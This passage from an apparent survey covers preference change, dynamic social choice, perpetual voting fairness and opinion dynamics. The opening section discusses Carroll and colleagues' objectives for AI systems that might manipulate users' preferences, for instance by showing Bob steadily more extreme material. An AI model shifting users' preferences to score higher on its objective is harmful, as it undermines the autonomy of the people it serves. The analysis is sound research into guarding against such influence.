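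The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the permitted policies, the system picks a Pareto optimal one. It never has to compare one version's ratings with another's. ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob and Diana, though, ParetoUD permits only inaction.

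ParetoUD can also rule out an action because of preferences that a person might never have. Suppose the system could teach Bob to check sources, which would keep him in his natural outlook. Natural Bob rates the lessons at 20 per period and inaction at 10. Influenced Bob rates the lessons at −150 and inaction at −100. Bob would never adopt the influenced outlook if he took the lessons, but ParetoUD still rules them out because influenced Bob prefers inaction. For a group, inaction is also hard to define. If MoveOn backs no cause this month, that will also affect what its members think.

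Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also say that they used their own moral judgement to decide which outcomes are bad.

### Earlier and later selves

Some apparent changes in preferences can be redescribed so that the underlying preference stays the same. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably not at ninety. We can describe him as always wanting to enjoy himself and expecting to enjoy theme parks less, so he can decline the offer. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker urged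 their colleagues to treat tastes as fixed and explain all behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. Bob's case is harder to explain with fixed preferences because his two outlooks disagree about the same event.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers a man who wanted to be a poet for many years but no longer does. When he had this desire, it was not conditional on his still having it later. If a rational person gives equal weight to everything he wants at any time in his life, the old ambition still gives him a reason to write poems. Parfit expected few people to accept this. But someone who ignores past desires because he no longer has them needs to explain why he should care about future desires, which he doesn't have now either. On the *present-aim theory*, a person should act on what he wants now, while on the *self-interest theory*, he should do what is best for his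 life as a whole.

In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document making the gift, which only his wife can revoke, and she promises never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. His wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The present-aim theory gives Alice and the nobleman an answer at any given time, but it doesn't help the assistant or the wife choose between the earlier and later instructions.

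Pettigrew's solution is to treat the person as a group. In his words, he should see himself as "a corporate entity, a collective", made up of past, present and future selves, as Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, puts it. Each self has a *local* utility for an outcome, which reflects its own values. The person should choose by a *global* utility, which is a weighted average of the local ones:

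global utility of an outcome = Σ weight of self t × utility of the outcome for self t

where the sum runs over the selves who exist if that outcome comes about.

One of his cases is Aneri, who has to choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. The conservation job suits her present values. Police work doesn't, but it would make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her old ones. Pettigrew gives no numbers at this point, so suppose that conservation is worth 10 to her now and later. Police work is worth 4 to her present self and 11 to the police officer she would become. If her present self has weight w and her future self 1 − w, the global utilities are:

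- conservation: 10
- police: 4w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 7w

Aneri should join the police only if w is below 1/7. If she counts one self for each of the next thirty years and weights each the same as her present self, police work has the higher score, about 10.8. Equal weights therefore favour whichever self will last longest, much as real-time reward does with a long horizon.

L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experiences prompted much of this debate, objects that people don't know enough to choose this way. Aneri can't know what police work would be like for someone with values she has never held, so she can't give it a utility. Pettigrew replies that Aneri can consider several utilities she might come to have and judge how likely each is, for example by asking other recruits. Paul answers that a person who decides based on statistics about others isn't choosing authentically.

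Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but raise two further problems. Aneri's present utility for police work may already include her concern for the officer she would become, in which case giving that officer a separate weight would count the concern twice. People's plans can also become inconsistent if they reassess the weights at each decision. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If he always gives most weight to his present self, he will sign up at forty and, if he can, cancel at seventy.

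Approval in hindsight can be a poor guide even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, the risk will be gone. Yet if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had this one rather than another. Few people would take her future gladness as a reason not to wait.

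The same difficulty affects a common test for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. The test is whether people think afterwards that the nudge made them better off. Pettigrew reports Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew would instead require approval both before and after the nudge, judged by global utilities. ParetoUD extends this idea to policies with many steps, but gives each version of the person a separate veto instead of averaging their ratings.

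### Economists on changing tastes

Many economists have left the moral question aside and studied what a person with changing tastes will do. Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) discusses a potential addict. At first he would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and he least wants to become addicted. Once he has tried it, however, he prefers to go on. A *naive* chooser starts, intending to stop, and ends up addicted. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that his later self wouldn't stop, so he settles for his second choice and never starts.

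In 1955 Robert Strotz described two remedies for changing tastes. A person can bind his later self in advance, or he can consider only plans that his later self will follow. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives conditions under which an observer can tell from someone's preferences over decision problems that he plans in the second way. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers of a single good adopt the same plan. In those cases a fixed utility function can represent the plan, so the changing tastes don't affect what the person does. He is also less exposed to Dutch books, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

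None of this determines which self should prevail. Almost everyone sides with the earlier self when the choice involves a dangerous drug. But suppose someone would like to see one opera, would rather see none than become a devotee, and would want to keep going after the first. This choice has the same structure, so a sophisticated chooser, who foresees the change in his preferences, would never see an opera.

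Von Weizsäcker, who began writing in 1971 on tastes that respond to consumption, judges changes in preferences by a measure of welfare that rises with every step people welcome at the time. Suppose a diner always most wants a dish one degree hotter than she is used to, and likes other dishes less the further they are from that. If she is used to no chilli at all, she prefers degree 1 to degree 0, but degree 0 to degree 3. She can still reach degree 3 by moving up one degree at a time, and she welcomes every step. By this measure, she is therefore better off at degree 3 than at degree 0, and better off still at degree 30.

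A defender of the long-run measure can point out that the diner agreed to every step and that at degree 3 she has no wish to go back. But the same measure would rise if a system showed Bob slightly more extreme material every week, as long as he always wanted the next step. Accepting the measure therefore means accepting that a person's earlier self can reject the next step but not the eventual outcome. Carroll and colleagues note that Jon Elster criticised von Weizsäcker's assumptions in 1979, partly over which perspective should ground judgements of welfare.

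### From one person to a population

A group has many people, each of whom may have several selves. We can picture this as a table with a row for each person and a column for each period. Each cell holds one person's judgement at one time. Suppose three people are considering a permanent rule, and 1 means that a person approves of it in that period:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Majority for the person |
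|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Majority for the period | Yes | No | No | |

If each person first takes a majority among her own selves, two of the three people favour the rule, so the group adopts it. If the group first takes a majority in each period, the rule loses in two of the three periods, so the group rejects it. Both methods count the same cells, but in a different order. Social choice theorists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, and usually state it with political issues instead of periods.

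Both orders have advantages. A group that starts with people treats each life as a unit, so a member who approves of the rule for most of her life counts as a supporter. Pettigrew's method would work this way if everyone applied it before voting. A group that starts with periods does what real organisations do, since an assembly can only ask its members what they think at the time. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to a society by treating its combined preferences as a single changing reward function, which means combining members' preferences within each period before combining the periods. A third method counts all nine cells equally, and the rule then loses by five to four. Counting by period also rejects the rule here, but the two methods disagree on some other tables.

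If the decision affects what people want, the group needs a separate table of preferences for each option. Suppose everyone comes to like the rule if the group adopts it and loses interest if the group rejects it. Almost all the entries in the table for adoption are then approvals, and almost all those in the table for rejection are disapprovals. Whichever option the group chooses, its members will later agree that it was right. Changing the order of counting can't settle the question, because the group first has to choose which table to count.

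With sums of utility, the order makes no difference. Suppose the cells show how much each person gains or loses from the rule in each period:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Adding either the row totals or the column totals gives 2, so the group adopts the rule. But if person 3's unit is twice the size of everyone else's, we have to double her numbers, which changes the total to −1, and the group rejects the rule. A sum therefore needs units that mean the same for different people and for the same person at different times.

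One way to fix the units is to give everyone's worst alternative a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) derive two versions of this method by weakening Arrow's conditions. One version sets the scale using only the currently available alternatives, and the other uses all possible alternatives, available or not.

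The choice of scale can reverse the result for Bob. With only two actions, both versions of Bob now rate their preferred action at 1 and the other at 0. If Bob starts with his natural outlook, doing nothing earns 1 in every period, while converting him loses a point in the first period that later periods never make up. The system therefore leaves him alone, however long the horizon. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one for the same reason. It also leaves Diana on the couch.

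The planner's choice of scale also affects her reasons to change people's preferences. Suppose Ann's favourite cause is one that her group can't afford, and on a scale covering all possible causes the best affordable one is worth only 0.3 to her. The planner can raise this to 1 by persuading Ann that the affordable cause is the best of all, as the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the scale covers only affordable causes, the best of them is already worth 1 to Ann, and the planner gains nothing by changing her mind in this way. In a larger group, the planner would still gain by bringing members into agreement, because one cause could then be worth 1 to all of them. Carroll and colleagues raise the same concern about Parkes and Procaccia's model.

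The order matters again if the planner cares about the worst-off person instead of the total. Suppose Ann and Ben share two decisions. If they take turns, Ann gets 10 and then 0, while Ben gets 0 and then 10. If they compromise, each gets 4 both times. A planner who first adds up each person's utilities over the two periods finds that the worst-off person gets 10 from taking turns and 8 from compromising, so she lets them take turns. A planner who first finds the lowest utility in each period and then adds these up gets 0 + 0 = 0 from taking turns and 4 + 4 = 8 from compromising, so she chooses the compromise.

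## Fairness across a sequence of votes

A group can treat its members fairly by taking turns, even when no single decision pleases everyone. Majority voting doesn't make the group take turns. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) describes five friends who have dinner together every week. Three want French food and two want Indian. If they vote by majority and nobody's taste changes, after ten weeks they will have had ten French dinners and no Indian ones. A proportional split would be six French dinners and four Indian ones.

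Each of the ten decisions looks fine by itself. French food is the Condorcet winner every week, so a Condorcet-consistent rule has to pick it every week. To do better, the group needs a rule that takes account of who won before.

In the models that follow, both the preferences and the alternatives may change from round to round, so the friends could choose a restaurant one week and a film the next. The decisions do not cause these changes, so a planner who cares only about the total reward could make each decision separately, but one who cares how the wins are distributed could not.

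### Maximising a product

*Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2017) develops one approach, which is to add up each member's utility over all rounds and maximise the product of these totals. This product is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Suppose five friends have dinner together once a week for ten weeks. A French dinner is worth 1 to each of three friends and 0 to the other two, and an Indian dinner is the reverse. If f of the dinners are French, Nash welfare is f³ × (10 − f)². It is highest, at 3,456, with six French dinners and four Indian ones, which matches the three-to-two split among the friends. Five French dinners give 3,125, seven give 3,087 and ten give 0.

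A planner who maximises the product of people's utilities has to multiply their long-run totals, not their utilities in each round. Suppose Ann and Ben can either accept a weekly compromise worth 1 to each of them or take turns getting 3 and 0. Taking turns gives both of them more in the long run, but multiplying the utilities in each round would favour the compromise. The order of the calculation also matters for a planner who cares about the worst-off person.

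Nash welfare doesn't require the planner to compare Ann's units with Ben's. If Ann doubles all her utilities, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. But adding a constant to her utilities can change the ranking, so a planner who maximises Nash welfare needs to know what counts as zero for each member. Kulkarni and Neth's CUC-invariance is the opposite, allowing a separate constant for each member but not a separate multiplier.

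She also doesn't know what people will want next month. Freeman and colleagues give her two simple algorithms. *Greedy* picks the alternative that makes the product highest at the end of the current round. *Proportional Fair* divides each member's utility for an alternative by what that member has already received, and picks the alternative with the highest sum. Suppose Ann has 1 so far and Ben has 3, and they can choose x, worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Ben, or y, worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben:

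| | x | y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | (1 + 2) × (3 + 3) = 18 | (1 + 3) × (3 + 1) = 16 | x |
| Proportional Fair | 2/1 + 3/3 = 3 | 3/1 + 1/3 = 3⅓ | y |

Both algorithms need a special procedure for members who have received nothing, because the product is then zero and Proportional Fair would have to divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues treat these members as if they had an infinitely small amount, which gives them priority. Proportional Fair can still leave someone at zero when another choice would have given everybody something. In its favour, Freeman and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four axioms must agree with it. One axiom is that changing a member's units makes no difference, and another is that if all members have received the same amount and each values just one alternative, at 1, the alternative with the most supporters wins.

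They tested the algorithms on twelve computer applications competing for two boosts of electrical power in each of 497 rounds. Both algorithms reached about 80% of the Nash welfare that a planner who knew the future could have achieved. In an earlier version of the paper, *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (2016), they also simulated twenty members in two equal groups, one with much more to gain in the first half of the rounds and the other in the second half. The two algorithms reached less than 30% in that simulation. The best plan was to favour the first group until the switch and then compensate the second, but an algorithm that can't foresee the switch starts compensating too early.

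These percentages make each member's loss seem larger than it is because they compare products. With twenty members, 30% of the best product corresponds to a typical loss of about 6% per member.

### Weighting voters by their past wins

Lackner's *perpetual voting* requires less information from voters, who only say which alternatives they approve of in each round. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds so far in which she approved of the winner. Most of Lackner's rules give each voter a weight that depends on past results, and the alternative whose supporters have the most total weight wins.

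One of them, *Perpetual PAV*, adapts a nineteenth-century method called Proportional Approval Voting. A voter who has won s times has a weight of 1 / (1 + s). If ties go to French food, the five friends' first five dinners are:

| Week | Total weight for French | Total weight for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1½ | 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 1½ | 1 | French |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | French |
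| 5 | ¾ | 1 | Indian |

After ten weeks they have had six French dinners and four Indian ones. The rule produced this split without anyone specifying the number of groups or their sizes.

Lackner proposes three axioms for such rules. Unlike the static axioms, they apply to whole histories of votes:

- *Simple proportionality*: if n voters each approve of a single alternative and never change their minds, then over n rounds each voter wins as often as there are voters who share her view, counting herself.
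- *Independence of uncontroversial decisions*: adding a round in which everyone approves of the same single alternative doesn't affect the other rounds.
- *Bounded dry spells*: there is a limit, which may depend on the number of voters, to how many rounds in a row anyone can lose.

Perpetual PAV satisfies only the first. Suppose the friends agree on nine other matters before they start choosing restaurants, so everyone's weight falls to 1/10. One French dinner now lowers a French supporter's weight only to 1/11, so French food wins six weeks in a row before the others get an Indian dinner. With enough unanimous decisions beforehand, the minority's losing streak can be any length. A chair who wants to help the majority could therefore fill the early agenda with such decisions.

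*Perpetual Reset* raises a voter's weight by 1 after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. With n voters, nobody loses more than 2n − 3 times in a row, or seven times for the five friends. But the rule alternates between French and Indian food, so each side gets five dinners out of ten and the majority gets less than its share.

*Perpetual Consensus* is the only one of Lackner's eight rules that satisfies all three axioms. Every voter starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the winners lose a total weight of n, the number of voters, divided equally between them, and then every voter gains 1. If everyone wins, each voter loses 1 and gains 1, so easy decisions leave the weights unchanged. After the friends' first dinner, each French supporter loses 5/3 and gains 1, which leaves her with 1/3, while the others rise to 2. After five weeks, with three French dinners and two Indian, everyone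 is back at 1.

In *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2023) prove that a simpler rule, with weights that depend only on how often a voter has won or only on how often she has lost, cannot have bounded dry spells. Weights based only on losses can't even achieve simple proportionality. Their earlier paper, *Perpetual Voting* (2021), also considers rules that calculate a voter's new weight from her previous weight and whether she has just won. They construct one that has bounded dry spells and ignores uncontroversial decisions, which they admit is far from simple or intuitive. They leave open whether any rule of this kind can satisfy all three axioms.

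A group could instead draw a voter by lot each time and let her choose. This is proportional on average, but over a short sequence chance can leave some people with less than their share. In Lackner's simulations with twenty voters and twenty decisions, a lottery like this did worse than most of the rules that keep a record.

But keeping a record gives voters a new reason to lie. Suppose one of the French supporters claims in the first week to want only Thai food. French and Indian food now have two votes each, and French wins the tie. Because her stated choice lost, she keeps her full weight of 1. In the second week she votes honestly, so French food has a total weight of ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 and wins another tie with Indian. If she had been honest in both weeks, Indian food would have won the second. Lackner calls this the freerider effect, and Freeman and colleagues believe that no fair rule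 can avoid it in general.

### What a rule can promise to groups

Lackner shows that no voting rule can guarantee every voter her fair share of wins when opinions change. Fair share here means that a voter who has half the group on her side in every round wins at least half the rounds, rounded down. Suppose eight voters choose between A and B in each of three rounds, and each voter has a different one of the eight possible sequences of votes, from AAA to BBB. Every voter then has half the group on her side in every round, so she is owed 1½ wins, which rounds down to 1. But whichever three winners the group picks, one voter wanted the opposite in every round and so wins none.

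The eight voters have different allies in each round. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, therefore make promises only to groups that agree. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve of some common alternative. If s of the n voters agree in k rounds, the group is owed

ℓ = k × s / n, rounded down

wins. Two of the five friends who agree for ten weeks are owed four dinners, and if they agree in only five of the weeks they are owed two.

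Two axioms count differently whether a group has received the ℓ wins it is owed. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) requires at least ℓ rounds in which some member of the group approves of the winner. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires the same member to approve of the winner in at least ℓ rounds. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, voter 1 approves of a and b in all eight rounds, voter 2 approves of a and c, and two other voters never approve of any of these. The first two voters are owed four wins. If b and c each win twice, PJR is satisfied but EJR is not, because each of the two voters has won only twice. Picking a four times would have given both of them four wins. Each axiom also has a weak version, which protects only groups that agree in every round.

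How much a rule can promise depends on what the planner knows in advance:

| Rule | What the planner has to know | Strongest guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Past and present votes | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | Also the number of rounds | Weak EJR |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All votes in all rounds | EJR |

Sequential Phragmén treats each decision as a load of 1, which it divides among the winner's supporters. It picks the alternative whose supporters would have the lowest maximum load afterward. In the first week of the dinner example, a French dinner would put ⅓ on each of three people and an Indian dinner ½ on each of two, so French wins. In the second week, another French dinner would bring its supporters to ⅔, while an Indian dinner would bring its supporters to ½, so Indian wins. The rule doesn't use the total number of rounds, so its guarantee holds after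 every round, not just the last.

The Method of Equal Shares shows why changing opinions make fairness harder. Each voter gets a budget of 1, and the supporters of a winning alternative pay n/T for it in total, where n is the number of voters and T is the number of rounds. Suppose three voters face six decisions, so each decision costs ½. Voters 2 and 3 approve of b every time. Voter 1 approves of a in the first three rounds and of nothing after that. The rule picks b in the first three rounds because two supporters can share its price, while voter 1 saves her money. By the time voters 2 and 3 run out, voter 1 no longer approves of anything, so she never gets the one win she was owed.

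According to Chandak and colleagues, Elkind and others have since proved that no rule can guarantee EJR without information about future votes, even if the number of rounds is given in advance. It is not known whether a rule can guarantee weak EJR when the number of rounds is not given. Proving that one can would solve a well-known problem about electing committees. Little more could be guaranteed, because if a group could claim its ℓ wins with even slightly fewer members than the formula requires, in some cases no sequence of decisions would satisfy every claim.

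Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, show that every sequence of votes has an outcome satisfying EJR+ and one satisfying full justified representation (FJR), both of which are stronger than EJR. EJR+ requires that a large enough group that agrees often enough either gets its proportional share overall or is represented in every round in which it agrees (*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*). Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, prove that checking whether a sequence of decisions is proportional is harder than checking an elected committee, although efficient methods exist for some special cases. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies how to check whether an outcome satisfies FJR and how to find one that does.

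Proportional rules do not necessarily reduce total satisfaction by much. Chandak and colleagues applied their rules to ballots from American general elections in 2020 and 2022, treating the offices and ballot measures as a sequence of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting distributed wins more equally than the method actually used, with almost the same average. They caution that the political data need much more analysis.

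Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, ask instead how often the unluckiest voter must lose. If two people always want different things, one of them must lose at least half the time, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues limit the number of conflicts. With two alternatives, two voters conflict in a round if there is no alternative they both approve of, and C is the largest number of conflicts between any pair. They prove that a planner can keep each voter's losses over T rounds to roughly √(T × C), apart from logarithmic factors, so losses become a smaller share of rounds if conflicts do.

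Majority voting has no such guarantee. Suppose one voter objects to A every week, two different people object to B each week, and everyone else accepts both. A always wins because it has fewer opponents, so the same voter loses every time, although no pair of voters has more than one conflict. Always siding with the voter who has the most losses also fails, since it can leave someone losing about half the time. A rule that does work multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor just above 1 after each loss and picks the alternative that adds least to the total weight. Its bound is somewhat weaker than √(T × C).

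### When the minority comes round

Under all these axioms, a voter counts as winning whenever they approve of the result at the time. If decisions also change preferences, a minority can count as satisfied because it has come to want what the majority chose.

Suppose the two friends who like Indian food give it up and want French food after three defeats in a row. The majority never changes. Ten weeks under two different rules give these results:

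| | French dinners | Indian dinners | Minority's recorded wins | Minority's wins by its original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Perpetual PAV | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under Perpetual PAV, the minority never loses three times in a row, so it keeps its original preference and wins four times. Under majority voting, it loses three times, changes its mind and wins the next seven. By number of wins, everyone does better under majority voting. Majority voting also has a higher Nash welfare (10³ × 7² = 49,000, against 3,456) and satisfies EJR over the ten weeks, even though the minority never gets the food it originally wanted.

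A guarantee that must hold after every round gives some protection here. It entitles the minority to one win after three weeks, so majority voting has already violated it by then. But this protection disappears if the two friends change their minds after a single defeat. French food wins the first week under majority voting, Perpetual PAV and Sequential Phragmén, and from then on everyone wants it. The minority is counted as winning nine weeks out of ten, and the guarantee holds every week.

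The theorems still hold when votes depend on earlier decisions. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR for every possible sequence of votes without using future votes, so the guarantee also covers sequences that its own decisions help to produce. Kozachinskiy and colleagues allow for this explicitly by describing perpetual voting as a game in which an adversary chooses everyone's approvals in each round and may react to earlier decisions. Their bound still depends only on whether a voter approved of the winner at the time. Proportional Approval Voting can't be used if votes depend on the results, because it needs every vote in advance.

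No published result seems to guarantee a minority its share while accounting for how the decisions changed its preferences. Freeman and colleagues suggest modelling changing preferences with a Markov decision process but leave this to future work. Parkes and Procaccia's model includes transitions between preferences but does not require fairness over time.

Counting wins by original preferences wouldn't be a good fix, because if the two friends have really come to love French food, the group would owe them four Indian dinners that nobody wants. The planner could instead ask what the minority would have wanted if the group had used a proportional rule from the start. In the first version of the example, the two friends would still want Indian food, so their seven recorded wins wouldn't count. In the second, they would have changed their minds anyway, so the wins would count. To apply this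 test, the planner needs a transition model as well as a record of votes, and she has to choose a proportional rule for the comparison.

The recorded wins can also hurt the minority later. Suppose that in the second version, under Perpetual PAV, the two friends go back to wanting Indian food after week 10. Each of them has nine recorded wins and a weight of 1/10, while each of the others has ten wins and a weight of 1/11. French food therefore wins for at least the next four weeks, although the group has not yet had an Indian dinner.

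## How preferences spread between people

Members revise their rankings independently of each other in the social choice MDP, whereas they influence each other directly in models of opinion dynamics. Most of these models leave out the group's decisions.

An influence network records how much weight each person gives to everyone's opinion, including their own. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, uses this small example, in which every row adds up to 1:

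| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to choose x or y as a group. Ann listens to both of the others, while Ben and Cara listen only to Ann and themselves. Each holds an opinion between 0 (strongly for y) and 10 (strongly for x). Ann starts at 10, Ben at 0 and Cara at 4, so a majority prefers y.

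### Four ways to revise an opinion

In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ × xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and the sum runs over everyone. In the first round Ann moves to 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2.

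| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 2.64 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 2.96 | 5.01 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A majority prefers y at the start, x after one round and y from the second round on, so the outcome of a vote could depend on when it is held.

DeGroot's process always ends in agreement if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion. If no one gives weight to their own opinion, the group may never agree. For example, if Ann averaged only Ben's and Cara's opinions while they copied hers, Ann would move to 2 and the others to 10, and they would then swap these opinions in every round.

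Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model lets people keep some attachment to their first opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = s × Σ wᵢⱼ × xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0)

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how open a person is to influence, and it can differ from person to person. When s = 1 for everyone, this is DeGroot's model. When s = ½ for everyone, discussion brings Ann, Ben and Cara closer together, but they never agree. Ann settles at 7.33, Ben at 1.22 and Cara at 4.56.

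Under *bounded confidence*, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied in 2002, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In this network, each person drops the distant opinions and scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. If people ignore anyone more than 5 points away, nobody moves, because Ann is 6 points from Cara and 10 from Ben. With a limit of 6, Ann and Cara move towards each other and ignore Ben at first. After four rounds Ann is at 5.99, close enough to Ben to start listening to him, and all three eventually settle at about 3.7. The group can also split permanently. With a limit of 5 and Cara starting at 5 instead of 4, Ann and Cara agree on about 6.6 while Ben stays at 0.

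In *majority dynamics*, each person holds opinion x or y. They adopt the view held by more than half of the people they listen to, and keep their own view if there is a tie. Suppose Ann listens to Ben and Cara, who each listen only to her. Ann starts with x and the others with y. If all three update at once, Ann switches to y while Ben and Cara switch to x, and all three keep switching back and forth forever. Now suppose one randomly chosen person updates at a time. If Ann goes first, she switches to y and everyone agrees. If Ben or Cara goes first, that person switches to x, Ann then faces a tie and keeps her view, and the last person eventually switches to x too. So x spreads to everyone with probability ⅔, although only Ann preferred it at the start. *Majority-based Preference Diffusion on Social Networks* (Zehmakan, 2024) cites a 1980 proof that such a process always settles if people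 update one at a time, while simultaneous updates can alternate between two profiles forever.

Any of these rules could supply the transition probabilities of an MDP, but Parkes and Procaccia's method would then shrink the problem much less. Their planner only counts how many members of each type hold each ranking. In a network, she also has to know where those members are. She can treat Ben and Cara as interchangeable because their positions mirror each other, but if Ann and Ben exchange opinions, the group's opinions will evolve differently. In a large, irregular network, hardly any two people have equivalent positions, so counting does little to reduce the number of states.

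### When the opinion is a ranking

People cannot average rankings the way they average numbers in DeGroot's model. They could instead copy the majority view on each pair of alternatives, but this can leave them without a ranking. Suppose Dina listens to three members with the rankings from Condorcet's paradox: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If she adopted the majority view on every pair, she would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle.

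Brill, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Pairwise Diffusion of Preference Rankings in Social Networks*, prevent this by letting people swap only neighbouring alternatives. At each step a person considers a random pair. If the two are next to each other in her ranking, and more than half of the people she listens to disagree with her about them, she swaps them. She always has a proper ranking, but which one she ends up with may be a matter of luck. Suppose Dina starts with B, A, C:

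- If she considers A and B first, she moves to A, B, C and stays there. Most of the others prefer C to A, but B stands between them.
- If she considers A and C first, she moves to B, C, A and stays there. Most of the others prefer A to B, but C stands between them.

Preferences can also cycle over time. In Brill and colleagues' version of the example, the member who ranks A, B, C listens to Dina as well. If the two reconsider A and B at the same time, each adopts the order the other has just given up, and they can swap orders this way indefinitely.

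Influence can even produce a ranking that nobody held. Put the same three members in a ring, so that member 1 (A, B, C) listens only to member 3 (C, A, B), member 2 (B, C, A) only to member 1, and member 3 only to member 2. The following sequence is possible:

1. Member 1 swaps B and C, then A and C, and now ranks C, A, B.
2. Member 2 swaps B and C, and now ranks C, B, A.
3. Member 3 swaps A and B, and now ranks C, B, A.
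4. Member 1 swaps A and B, and now ranks C, B, A.

Everyone now has the reverse of member 1's original ranking. Brill and colleagues prove that with up to three alternatives, a ring can settle on any ranking that respects the comparisons everyone agreed on at the start. These three members agreed on no comparisons, so they can settle on any of the six rankings, depending on the order in which they talk. Unanimous comparisons never change in any network, because nobody ever hears a majority against them.

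Whether the swapping ever stops depends on the network. Brill and colleagues show that it must stop if influence never returns to its source, as in a strict hierarchy. It may continue forever in a ring, where a single dissenter can pass her view to the next person and then revert to the majority view, so that the dissent keeps moving around the ring. If the person who updates is chosen at random, this movement eventually stops with probability 1.

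Zehmakan proves that the process always settles if influence runs both ways along every link. The proof counts the pairs of alternatives on which the two people at each link disagree, and adds these counts over all links. A person swaps a pair only when more than half of her contacts disagree with her about it, so each swap lowers the total by at least one. The total can't fall below zero, so people must eventually stop swapping. The argument fails for one-way links, because a person's swap can then create disagreements with people who are influenced by her but don't influence her. According to Zehmakan, the general case of one-way influence is still open.

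The proof also shows that when people update one at a time in a large network, the process almost always ends within n × m × α⁴ updates, where n is the number of people, m the number of links and α the number of alternatives. For a Facebook network with 4,039 users and 88,234 links that Zehmakan used in experiments, and three alternatives, the limit is about 29 billion updates, or seven million per user. This is a worst case, though Zehmakan constructs networks in which the number of updates grows with the square of n. Agreement can come much faster in networks where everyone has the same number of contacts and the links mix the members well. If everyone updates at once and one ranking has a clear majority on every pair, all members almost always adopt it within a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of n.

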